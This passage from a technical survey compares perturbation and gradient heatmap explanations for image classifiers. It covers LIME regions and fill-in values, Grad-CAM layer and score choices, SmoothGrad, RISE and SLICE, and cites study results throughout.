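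They therefore set the weights of another network by hand. Its input images contain patches of several colors on a dark background. The network detects the colors, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common color. By design, every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background does not matter. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable in size to a small ordinary classifier.

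Each heatmap was compared with the known answer using an F1 score, which combines how much of the heat falls on relevant pixels with how many of the relevant pixels it covers. LIME's score depended on the program that drew the regions. It did not reach 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's method, which merges similar neighboring pixels. It reached 0.5 but not 0.6 with Quickshift, and it reached 0.6 with SAM (Segment Anything Model), a large pretrained network that outlines objects.

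This test favored SAM because the patches are plain shapes that are easy to outline and are exactly what the network counts. Regions help when they match the evidence the model uses, but object outlines do not always match it. A trained classifier may rely on something that crosses object borders, such as a texture, or on a small part of one object.

The same network provides the missing evidence that the fill-in value matters. Occlusion passed at 0.5 when it covered regions with the true background color (20 in red, green and blue) and failed when it used black (0 in all three). Few people could see the difference, but the network responded differently to the two colors, probably because its designers also made it respond erratically to unfamiliar colors, to imitate how trained networks behave on images unlike their training data.

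These erratic responses also undermined the usual tests of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues ranked heatmap methods by their insertion scores and compared this ranking with the one based on the known answer. The rank correlation was 0.42 for a network without the erratic responses and 0.02 for one with them. When they ranked the methods by deletion scores instead, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47. A perturbation explanation and the test used to evaluate it can therefore both go wrong when the model reacts to the paint covering part of the image rather than to the loss of that part.

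### Superpixels on scanned documents

Scanned documents are a hard case for superpixels, because the useful units are lines of text and table cells, which do not stand out as patches of color. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scans in 16 categories. They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, and changed only the regions. Some of their results were as follows:

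| Regions | Fit of LIME's additive model (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, plus the rest of the page as one region | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, plus the rest of the page cut by a 30-by-10 grid | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

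Text boxes drawn by a text-recognition program gave the best insertion and deletion scores and made repeated runs more alike than either superpixel program did. A 4-by-4 grid beat both superpixel programs on fit and insertion, but not on deletion. Cutting the page into many small pieces did not help, because more regions mean more weights to estimate from the same samples.

When the rest of the page becomes a region of its own, the insertion score drops from 0.764 to 0.179, even though the text boxes stay the same. The fill-in color may explain this drop more than the text does. LIME painted hidden regions black, so hiding the rest of the page turns white paper black, which probably affects the classifier more than hiding any line of text. If using only text boxes leaves the paper white throughout, the insertion test also starts from a much more normal page, which may account for part of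 the higher score with text boxes alone.

The study also looked at a known shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP scans carry an identification code that reveals the category, and earlier researchers had found that covering it lowers classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code most important in 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the blank paper around it, much as merging A and B hid the difference between them.

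The comparison covers only the 15 documents in which the text boxes revealed the code, so it leaves out any in which only SLIC did. Still, someone checking whether a classifier has learned a shortcut would almost certainly miss a code ranked 39th.

### Tools that let people change the steps

*Beyond Pixels* presents DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's superpixels with outlines from SAM. SAM often outlines both an object and its parts, so DSEG-LIME arranges the outlines in a tree, with a car above its doors and windshield. It scores the large objects first. If the user asks for more detail, it splits the most important objects into their parts and scores again. The user also sets how many objects to split and the minimum outline size, which was 500 pixels in the tests.

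*Beyond Pixels* tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with the network EfficientNetB4. When LIME used SAM's outlines, covering the regions it highlighted changed the predicted class for 72 photographs, compared with 33 to 44 when it used outlines from four older programs. The highlighted areas were also somewhat larger with SAM, which makes this test easier to pass. Keeping only the highlighted regions and covering the rest preserved the prediction for 77 photographs with SAM and 79 with Watershed, one of the older programs.

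In a survey, 87 people rated the explanations for 20 of the photographs on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations using SAM's outlines averaged 4.16, and those using the next best program's averaged 3.25. People may simply prefer maps that mark whole objects, and *Beyond Pixels* acknowledges that an explanation can seem intuitive without reflecting how the model works.

Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues describe ExpLIMEable, a dashboard for exploring LIME's settings on brain scans, in a paper of the same name. It offers four programs for drawing regions and updates the regions as the user adjusts a program's settings with sliders. It also places all the altered images on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and can limit the samples to those in the same cluster as the original scan. It records every explanation the user has tried, so the user can see which settings changed the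 result.

In a scenario the developers wrote to illustrate its use, a user finds that very large regions make most of the brain, including healthy tissue, appear to support the tumor diagnosis. The user then tries borders that keep the tumor whole and borders that split it. Laguna and colleagues had not yet run a user study or measured whether the selected samples improve the explanations.

LIMEcraft gives the user the most direct control. The user draws or uploads an outline around something in the picture, and the program divides the inside and the outside separately, so no region crosses the line. The user also sets the number of regions on each side. This can bring out detail that automatic superpixels miss. In one photograph of a skin lesion, LIME split the lesion into only two regions but the surrounding skin into many.

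The tool also lets the user change the selected area in ways other than hiding it, such as recoloring, enlarging, rotating or removing it. Such edits could test the "retro" model, since they can change a color without hiding anything. *LIMEcraft* tried them on a skin-lesion classifier with an accuracy of about 65 percent. For a picture of a harmless mole, the model gave the correct class a probability of 55 percent. After the lesion's color was changed, it gave a different benign condition a probability of 99.8 percent. Removing hairs from the picture made melanoma the most probable class. This is worrying because hairs should not affect the diagnosis.

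Twenty people tried LIMEcraft and ordinary LIME on five everyday photographs and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. They most valued being able to draw their own regions and interact with the explanation. Their answers were divided on whether editing the image made a model's weaknesses easier to find and whether they would use the tool again. The survey asked for opinions and did not test whether anyone understood the model better.

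### Can the user shape the answer?

A user who draws the regions also decides which explanations are possible. Laguna and colleagues hope that clinicians will eventually choose settings that give "a faithful explanation aligned with their mental model." Faithfulness and alignment conflict when the model does something the clinician does not expect. Someone who keeps moving sliders until the bright region covers the tumor may end up with a map that shows what they expected rather than what the model used.

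If the model ignores a region, hiding that region alone leaves the outputs unchanged, so its score stays near zero however it is outlined. The exception is when the fill-in itself changes the outputs, as black did in *AttributionLab*. But a user can still make an unimportant region look important by joining it to an important one, as with A and B. Splitting an important region makes it look less important. If A consists of seven pieces that each add 0.1 to the output, outlining them separately makes B, which also adds 0.1, tie for the most important region in the image. A user can do any of this without meaning to mislead, because each outline may look reasonable.

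Oversight is probably more common than manipulation. *LIMEcraft* acknowledges that people will not mark a lesion they have not noticed. The same applies to an identification code in the corner of a scan. Even a user looking for shortcuts cannot outline the ones they have not thought of.

Automatic regions are no more neutral than drawn ones. SLIC's regions hid the identification codes without anyone intending it, and a user who never looked at the regions would not have known. A drawn outline is at least visible, so another person can question it. As practical safeguards, the user can fix the regions and the fill-in value before seeing any scores, publish them with the heatmap, and repeat the explanation with a plain grid, which reflects nobody's expectations. If the grid shows a strong effect outside the drawn outlines, the user has missed something. *LIMEcraft* suggests turning the bright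 areas of a gradient heatmap into regions and testing those, which gives outlines that do not depend on what the user notices.

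## What can be set in a gradient explanation, and why there are fewer steps

Grad-CAM involves more choices than most software shows, and some of them change the heatmap a great deal. People complain that gradient methods have fewer adjustable steps because a Grad-CAM user names a class and a layer and gets a heatmap, while a LIME user can redraw the regions, look through the altered pictures and change the fill-in color before the model runs.

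### The choices inside Grad-CAM

A choice changes what the heatmap measures if it changes which numbers the method takes from the model or how it combines them. Other choices affect only how the finished map looks.

| Choice | Usual option | Some alternatives | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to explain | Class score of the top class | Another class, the probability, the difference between two classes | What the map measures |
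| Target layer | Last convolutional layer | Any earlier layer | What the map measures |
| Combining the gradients | Average over positions | Maximum, or no averaging (HiResCAM) | What the map measures |
| ReLU | Remove negative totals at the end | Keep them | Only the display |
| Enlargement | Bilinear interpolation | Show the raw grid | Only the display |
| Threshold and colors | Largest value becomes 1, with a cutoff of 15 percent for boxes | Any other scale or cutoff | Only the display |

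The ReLU is a display choice only when it is the last step. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ apply it to the gradients before adding them up, which changes the total at each position.

The choice of score matters most when two classes look alike. Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues review, explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. Suppose fur adds 5 to the scores for both "tiger cat" and "tabby," while stripes add 3 to "tiger cat" and 1 to "tabby." A map of the "tiger cat" score is brightest on the fur, but a map of the difference between the two scores gives the fur 0 and the stripes 2. Both maps are correct, but the second shows why "tiger cat" scored higher than "tabby."

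### How much the layer matters

Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer explains only the few layers above it, whereas a pixel gradient explains the whole network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the usual comparisons between the two are therefore unfair. They applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last layer of VGG11 and ResNet18, treating everything below the chosen layer as preprocessing.

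The test images were 2-by-2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. The score for each class in the grid was the share of positive heat that fell on the right photograph, so a uniform map would score 0.25. At the input, the gradient methods put heat almost as readily on the wrong photographs as on the right one. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very poorly at early layers, as did Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in finding objects therefore comes from its default layer rather than its formula.

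Earlier tests had similar results. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps for "tiger cat" in AlexNet and VGG-16 got steadily worse at shallower layers, whose filters cover less of the image and respond only to local detail. In Woerl and colleagues' retraining experiments, using an intermediate layer of ResNet-18 instead of the top one halved the signal-to-noise ratio.

Late layers help partly because their maps are coarse. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps for VGG11 with a Gaussian kernel 257 pixels wide, on images 448 pixels wide. The blurred maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

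Blurring helped only some combinations of method and network. It improved maps of gradient times pixel value on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization scrambles the signs of the contributions by centering each layer's inputs around zero. A blur width that works on one network may therefore not help on another.

These scores measure localization, but the network can still use evidence from the wrong quarter of a grid of photographs. To rule that out, Rao and colleagues also gave each photograph its own classifier head, so that the other three could not affect its score, and put the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted both corners even though only one could affect the score. LayerCAM, which does not average the gradients, highlighted the correct one. Choosing a good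 layer therefore doesn't fix the fault that averaging causes. Replacing the average with the maximum doesn't fix it either, because each channel still gets a single weight.

### Display choices can still change a result

In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues drew boxes around objects using the same heatmaps but three different cutoff rules. With a cutoff based on pixel values, the error on VGG-16 was 55.1 percent for their own method and 52.1 percent for Grad-CAM. With the other two rules, their method's error fell to between 45 and 46 percent and Grad-CAM's was between 49 and 52 percent, so changing only the cutoff rule reversed the ranking.

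A map that just gets brighter toward the middle of the picture had an error of about 48 percent, lower than Grad-CAM's under all three rules. Tuning the cutoff until the box fits the object changes the picture but doesn't reveal more about the model.

### Why the user cannot edit the gradients

Every explanation method eventually relies on numbers that the model produces and the user has to accept. A Grad-CAM user decides less before that point than a LIME user does. In LIME, the user chooses the regions, the combinations and the fill-in value before the model produces outputs for the altered images. In Grad-CAM, the user chooses the picture, the score and the layer, and the model's weights then determine every activation and derivative at that layer, 100,352 of each in VGG-16.

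The user can learn from reading these numbers. For instance, listing the channels with the largest weights and viewing their feature maps might reveal that one channel responds to water. But if the user changes a number, the map no longer describes the network they want to understand. In the earlier example with two channels, the channel weights are 1 and −0.5 and the class score is 3. A user who thinks the second channel should count in favor of the class could change −0.5 to 0.5, and the bottom right of the map would light up. That map would be correct for a network whose second trained weight is 2 instead of −2, which gives the picture a score of 5.

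Redrawing LIME's borders doesn't have this problem, because the outputs are still true measurements of the same model even if the new regions are badly chosen. The regions also don't depend on any network, so a user can test two classifiers with identical regions and fill-in values. Grad-CAM's grid and channels are specific to one network. VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid, ResNet-50 has 2,048 on a 7-by-7 grid, and channel 40 in one doesn't correspond to channel 40 in the other.

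Guided backpropagation is a warning about altering values partway through, because its cleaner pictures hardly changed when the network's weights were random.

You can legitimately intervene inside the network by changing an activation and then running the remaining layers again. The new score is a real measurement because the model has recomputed everything that depends on the change. But this is a perturbation method applied to feature maps instead of pixels. Rao and colleagues did this with occlusion, sliding a patch five cells wide over the feature maps of the middle and last layers.

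### A gradient as a very small perturbation

One can object that a gradient is itself the result of a perturbation. The derivative for pixel i is

∂S/∂x_i = lim (h → 0) [ S(x with h added to pixel i) − S(x) ] / h

Occlusion also changes part of the image and subtracts one output from another. In the five-step scheme for perturbation methods, a gradient map uses single pixels as regions, changes them one at a time, adds a tiny amount h to each pixel's original value, and scores the pixel by the change in output divided by h. On this view, gradient explanations have the same settings as perturbation explanations, but the definition of a derivative fixes them in advance.

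Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, develop this idea into a general framework called local function approximation. An explanation is a simple model g that imitates the complicated model f near a particular input x₀:

g* = the g in G that minimizes E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here G is a family of simple models, usually linear ones, ξ is a random alteration of the input, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input. The average E runs over all the alterations. Eight common methods fit this description, and they differ only in how they alter the input and what the simple model has to match:

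| Method | How it alters the input | What the simple model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks toward zero | The model's gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | The model's gradients |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | The model's outputs |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the whole input by a factor close to 1 | The model's gradients |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Multiplies the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | The model's gradients |
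| LIME | Sets random parts to zero, favoring small changes | The model's outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random parts to zero, with Shapley weighting | The model's outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one part at a time to zero | The fall in the model's output |

SmoothGrad's formula follows from fitting a linear model to f's gradients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the best fit is the single gradient with the smallest average squared distance from f's gradients. That is their mean, which SmoothGrad computes. In the earlier zigzag example, where the gradients are 7 and −3, the best single value is 2.

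The user defines a method in this framework by choosing four things: the family of simple models, the distribution of the alterations, the measure of mismatch, and whether to add the alterations to the input or multiply the input by them. Gradient methods and LIME therefore have the same number of settings. Han and colleagues add a penalty to the measure of mismatch to produce a new variant of SmoothGrad that marks only a few inputs.

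The framework also groups the methods in an unexpected way. Han and colleagues explained predictions for 100 test cases from each of two data tables, one on life expectancy and one on home loans. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave results similar to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad formed a separate group. The first group was better at identifying which inputs could be set to zero without changing the prediction much, and the second was better when the test added small amounts of noise instead. Han and colleagues prove more generally that if the model is more complicated than the explanation can be, an explanation that works for one set of alterations fails for some other set.

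This matters for judging heatmaps, because deletion tests make large changes and should favor methods based on large changes. However, the experiments used tables with 20 and 24 columns, not photographs, and didn't involve choosing regions, which takes so much of the effort in image explanations.

### Where Grad-CAM fits

Han and colleagues say Grad-CAM does not fit their framework. They place it among methods whose maps are independent of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the tests in which Grad-CAM's maps changed when the model's weights did.

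A simpler reason that Grad-CAM is not the best linear imitation of the upper layers is that it averages the gradients. In the earlier example with one channel, the activations in the top row are 4 and 2, their gradients are 0 and 4, and the score is 8. A linear model with those gradients as its weights reproduces the score exactly, while Grad-CAM's single weight of 1 gives 4 + 2 = 6. HiResCAM keeps the gradients separate, which makes it the same as gradient times input with the feature maps as the input, so it does fit the description of a best linear imitation.

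The objection therefore holds for pixel gradients and HiResCAM, but it applies to Grad-CAM only on networks where averaging changes nothing. It also depends on treating settings and adjustable steps as the same thing. A user can choose how much noise SmoothGrad adds, but would find little to correct in fifty slightly grainy copies of a photograph. With LIME, a user can recognize and fix problems in the regions, such as a border that cuts through a tumor.

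Gradient methods also give up the choice of alteration for a practical reason, which is speed. For an infinitesimal change, the effects of all the pixels simply add up, and one backward pass computes every derivative at once. Larger changes can interact, as with the cat's two ears, so a method has to run the model separately for each alteration it tests.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous LIME

The closest link between the two families comes from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, give the same explanation on average. Both add Gaussian noise to the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at the noisy inputs, while C-LIME uses only the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. When the noise has the same standard deviation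 σ for every input value and is independent between them, both methods converge to

weight of input i = cov( a_i, f(a) ) / σ²

where a is the noisy input, a_i is its i-th value, and the covariance measures how far that value and the model's output rise and fall together.

For example, let f(x) = x² and x = 3. The gradient at a noisy input a is 2a, which averages 6. C-LIME divides the covariance of a and a², which is 2 × 3 × σ² = 6σ², by σ². This also gives 6 and requires no derivatives.

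Both methods also have the same limit on how much their average maps can change when the input changes. If the model's gradient never exceeds M, the average maps for two inputs differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the maps then describe a blurrier version of the model.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree on average, but SmoothGrad needs fewer samples. In theory, the number of samples C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, while the number SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, C-LIME would have to estimate a weight for each value, which takes at least that many noisy copies. SmoothGrad gives a usable map with about fifty because each backward pass returns all the derivatives. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, both methods needed fewer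 samples than the theory predicts, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

The result also has little bearing on LIME as people normally use it on images. C-LIME does not use superpixels, mask parts of the image, weight samples differently or limit the number of inputs in the explanation. It resembles SmoothGrad because it lacks these parts of LIME, which are the ones a user would want to adjust.

### Replacing gradients with forward passes

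Some methods add perturbation steps to Grad-CAM's framework. Score-CAM keeps the weighted sum of feature maps but finds the channel weights without gradients:

1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by each enlarged map, which hides the places where that channel is inactive.
3. Run the classifier on each masked image and use the resulting score as the channel's weight.

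A user can inspect the masked images, which are an intermediate result. The user can also change the fill-in value, for example from a flat color to a blur, and the new scores are still real outputs of the model. But the user cannot freely redraw the masks, because each one has the shape of a channel's feature map, and if that shape changes, the score no longer measures that channel's effect. There are also many masks, 512 for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, and each requires one run of the model. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* notes that Score-CAM can favor regions that are highly active but irrelevant to the class.

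Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and measures the change in the score. In the earlier two-channel example, removing the first channel lowers the score from 3 to −1, and removing the second raises it from 3 to 4. Multiplying each channel's gradient by its total activation gives exactly the same contributions to the score, 1 × 4 = 4 for the first and −0.5 × 2 = −1 for the second. On a network with global average pooling, the extra runs therefore add no information beyond the gradients. They can add information on networks such as VGG-16, where several layers with ReLUs lie above the feature maps and the effect of removing a whole channel may differ from the estimate based on its gradient.

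### Averaging gradients over regions

Hartley and colleagues' SWAG (superpixels weighted by average gradients) adds superpixels, the most recognizable part of LIME, to a gradient explanation. It computes a guided backpropagation picture, divides the input image into about 300 SLIC superpixels, and gives each superpixel the average value of its pixels in that picture. The user can change the number of superpixels or their borders before the averaging.

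In SWAG, the regions are chosen after the model has run. Redrawing a border only changes how the program averages pixel values it already has, whereas in LIME it changes the pictures that the model classifies and so produces new measurements. Trying different regions in SWAG therefore takes almost no computation, and a user who merges two regions by mistake can separate them again without rerunning the model. But no choice of regions in SWAG can show how the model's output would change if a whole object were removed from the picture.

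The table shows some of Hartley and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with VGG-16 first and ResNet-50 second. Lower deletion scores are better:

| Method | Deletion score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, no regions | 0.051 / 0.074 | not reported |
| SWAG | 0.092 / 0.119 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 / 0.142 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.105 / 0.125 | 5.80 / 4.76 |
| RISE | 0.116 / 0.124 | 13.19 / 17.48 |

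SWAG did better than the other region-based methods, but worse than the pixel map it starts from. Using more regions improved its deletion score, but beyond 200 to 300 regions it became worse at outlining objects, so the best number depends on how the map will be used. Averaging over regions helped in a different test, which retrains the network after removing the highlighted pixels. On photographs of birds, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.173 for SWAG and 0.231 for guided backpropagation, where lower is better.

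SWAG's results depend heavily on the kind of gradient it averages. With plain gradients, its deletion score on ResNet-50 was 0.190 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.188 it got by averaging the output of an edge detector that ignores the model. Guided backpropagation did much better at 0.119, but its pictures hardly changed when the model's weights were random. A good deletion score is some evidence that the highlighted regions matter to the model, though it doesn't rule out that the pictures depend little on what the model learned.

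Gradients can also improve the regions that LIME tests. Hartley and colleagues modified SLIC to group pixels by similar gradient values instead of similar colors, then used the resulting regions in LIME. LIME's deletion score on VGG-16 improved from 0.107 to 0.082. Because gradients guide the choice of regions and LIME tests them by perturbation, the method doesn't rely on a person to notice every important part of the picture.

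### Adding reference images

*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement for Grad-CAM that changes only how the gradients are computed. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a single image, and these can be close to zero where the score has leveled off. Expected Grad-CAM draws baseline images at random from a reference set, blends each with the original image in a random proportion, and computes the gradients at the blends. It then accounts for how the original differs from each baseline, adds smoothing, and averages the results into channel weights.

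The user can now choose a reference set, a number of samples and an amount of smoothing. They can also inspect the blended images and replace an unsuitable reference set, which changes the images the model runs on. This lets them control the test, though less precisely than by drawing a region, because a blend alters the whole picture at once.

On VGG-16, Expected Grad-CAM had lower infidelity than Grad-CAM (4.99 against 8.12) and lower Max-Sensitivity (0.194 against 0.27). Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM were about as steady, with Max-Sensitivity of 0.192 and 0.19, and they use no reference images. The paper reports identical values for Ablation-CAM and Integrated Grad-CAM on seven of eight measures, although the two methods work quite differently. This may be a copying error, so comparisons with those two methods need caution.

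### Settings that the image determines

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* introduces ADAPT-CAM, which adds several settings to Grad-CAM and chooses their values automatically for each image. It calculates how strongly to reduce the weight of channels whose gradients change quickly, how large a neighborhood to use when measuring local contrast, and how many channels should dominate the map. Only the light final blur has a fixed strength.

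The number of channels illustrates the procedure. ADAPT-CAM ranks the channels by their contribution, adds up the contributions in that order, and finds the rank K where the running total bends most sharply. It then multiplies the weight of the channel ranked r by

exp( −(r − 1)/K )

The top channel keeps its full weight and the one ranked K + 1 keeps 37 percent. Across 200 photographs, K averaged 219 of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 (standard deviation 76) and 316 of the 768 in a vision transformer. A fixed K would therefore suit some images and networks better than others.

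The paper also tested fixed settings on 250 photographs with DenseNet-121. The insertion score was 0.674 with all settings adaptive, 0.664 with one exponent fixed at 1, and 0.665 with a fixed neighborhood of three cells. In the paper's main test, on 500 photographs, the fully adaptive method scored only 0.582 on the same network, so the choice of photographs or some other detail of the setup evidently mattered more than whether the settings were adaptive.

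An advantage of automatic settings is that users cannot keep adjusting them until the map looks right. But it is also harder to notice when the map depends on an arbitrary choice, because nobody sees the alternatives. A program could easily display K and let the user override it, but the user would have little reason to prefer 150 channels to 219.

### Which form of the claim survives

Gradient methods can have many settings. Expected Grad-CAM has at least as many as occlusion, and the choice of layer alone can determine whether a Grad-CAM map highlights the object. The number of steps a user can edit does not depend strictly on the method's family. SWAG has borders that the user can correct, while RISE generates its masks at random and has none.

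Grad-CAM runs the model only on the original picture, so after choosing a score and a layer, the user can't change what evidence the explanation collects. Perturbation methods give the user more control by letting them choose which altered pictures to try. Score-CAM and Expected Grad-CAM recover some of that control by running the model on altered pictures too.

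## Whether adjustable steps make explanations steadier or more accurate

Adjustable settings let a user improve a heatmap, but they also let two users get different heatmaps from the same model and picture. Many users never change the defaults, so the number of superpixels or the fill-in color is often chosen by a programmer who never saw the picture. Adjustable settings are useful if users can recognize a better setting when they try it, but otherwise they mostly give heatmaps more ways to differ.

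### How far settings move a heatmap

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) repeatedly made heatmaps for the same 1,735 ImageNet photographs, changing one setting at a time. They count plain gradients, CAM and Grad-CAM as having no settings in principle, which is true once the user has fixed the class and the target layer. Changing the settings of SmoothGrad, occlusion and LIME often changed the maps a great deal.

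The main setting in occlusion is the size of the square that hides part of the picture. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black 224-by-224-pixel image. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until the area was larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels left the map blank, because none of them hid enough of the ball to lower the score. The square has to suit the size of the evidence, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

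Even changing the square by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, affected the score for how well a map located the object in a photograph. The score's standard deviation was about 10 percent of its average, although the maps were nearly identical by SSIM.

LIME's maps changed even when the researchers varied only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. To compare settings, they averaged the insertion score over all photographs and recorded how much each setting moved this average. The number of superpixels moved it 130.5 times as much as the seed did.

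That ratio understates how much the seed affects individual images, because it is based on an average over 1,735 photographs. A new seed raises the score for some photographs and lowers it for others, and averaging shrinks these independent changes by a factor of about 42. Changing the number of superpixels probably shifts the scores of many photographs in the same direction, so its effect remains after averaging. When a doctor looks at the explanation for one scan, no averaging reduces the seed's effect.

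Increasing the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad can hide a difference between models. The study included versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. Plain gradient maps from these robust networks show clear outlines and hardly change under random noise. The robust ResNet-50 was less accurate, however, classifying only 56 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76 percent for the ordinary one. As the number of noisy copies increased, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map became more like the robust network's gradient map, with their similarity rising to as much as 1.4 times its earlier level. Someone who increases the smoothing to get a clearer map may therefore mistake a fragile model for a robust one.

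### When RISE does not settle

More samples should make a random method steadier. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested this by running RISE three times on each photograph with independent masks. They used 32,768 masks per run, about four times the usual number for ResNet-50. The three maps were close to one another for only 389 of 1,000 photographs. That count depends on their cutoff for "close", which was the most common distance between maps in their sample, so it isn't a general failure rate.

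One of the failures was a photograph of several goldfish. RISE normally leaves half of the picture visible, and that half almost always contained a goldfish. The score was therefore high whichever cells were hidden, so the samples gave little information about any one place. When Brunke and colleagues left only a tenth of the cells visible, the three runs agreed. In this case, adjusting a setting solved the problem for a reason the user could understand.

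However, they found no general rule for choosing the settings. A finer grid made the results of the runs more similar for one photograph and less similar for another. Changing the fill-in value could also move the bright area, in one case from a bird's left wing to its feet.

Brunke and colleagues conclude that people should not use the current perturbation methods in practice, which is stronger than their results require. Anyone can detect disagreement between runs by running RISE again. The fill-in value is a harder problem, because two fill-in values test the model on different pictures, and each map may be correct for the pictures used to make it.

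In a larger comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 17 methods with 20 measures and reports that the five best maintained their performance under other reasonable settings. This is compatible with the findings above because the comparison used rankings computed from many images. Changes to individual maps can cancel out in these rankings, as they do for LIME's seed, so a method can keep its rank even when its map of a particular photograph changes.

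### Steadying LIME

LIME can score the same region as supporting a class in one run and opposing it in another. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) shows this for some superpixels in a photograph of a cat, where the class was the predicted breed. This can easily happen when a superpixel has little influence, because its true weight is close to zero and the random sample determines the sign. The paper also blames LIME's black patches, which make the altered pictures so different from the original that the model's outputs swing widely.

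Their method, SLICE, changes two steps:

1. It refits LIME's additive model to thousands of random resamples of the altered pictures and their outputs. It removes every superpixel whose weight changes sign, then repeats the process with the others.
2. It replaces the black fill with a blur, and chooses the strength of the blur for each picture and model so that the additive model fits the outputs as well as possible.

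Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two datasets, with Inception v3 and ResNet-50, running each explanation 20 times. SLICE was more consistent than LIME for every combination of dataset and model. The blur alone gave most of the improvement, and removing unstable superpixels alone gave less.

They also covered the superpixels in order of importance and checked whether the class probability fell, as it should. With ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC photographs, they estimated a 32 percent chance that a LIME explanation would on balance move the probability the wrong way, compared with zero for SLICE. The gains over LIME on the usual insertion and deletion scores were small, with median differences of 0.01 or less. SLICE took 44.73 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 11.73 for LIME.

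The first of these accuracy tests used the same kind of blur as SLICE, which gives SLICE an advantage. The blur may also be very light, since Bora and colleagues illustrate strengths from 0.1 to 1 pixel, and a cat's ear blurred by one pixel is still recognizable. At such strengths, SLICE measures how the model responds to a slight loss of sharpness, which is closer to what a gradient measures than to the effect of removing the ear. Part of the steadiness therefore comes from giving SLICE an easier task. The program also chooses the blur and discards doubtful regions automatically, so the user no longer makes those decisions.

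### Variation from the model and from the explainer

If LIME gives different maps for two retrained networks, the networks may differ, or LIME may simply have drawn different samples. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate the two with a standard result from probability theory, the law of total variance:

Var(R) = Var_θ( E[R | θ] ) + E_θ( Var[R | θ] )

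Here R is the heatmap's value at one position, and θ is the weights of a network produced by a random training run. The first term is the model's part, the variance across networks of each network's average map. The second is the explainer's part, the variance between repeated explanations of one network, averaged over networks.

For example, suppose two networks are equally likely to come out of training, and LIME gives a region one of two equally likely scores for each:

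| | One LIME run | Another LIME run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second network | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages, 0.6 and 0.2, have a variance of 0.04. Within each network, the scores have a variance of 0.01. These add up to 0.05, the variance of all four scores.

Averaging ten LIME runs for each network would cut the explainer's part from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total would fall only to 0.041 because more sampling does not reduce the model's part. Measuring the two parts separately requires several explainer runs on each network. Chen and colleagues note that a single LIME run per network gives only the total.

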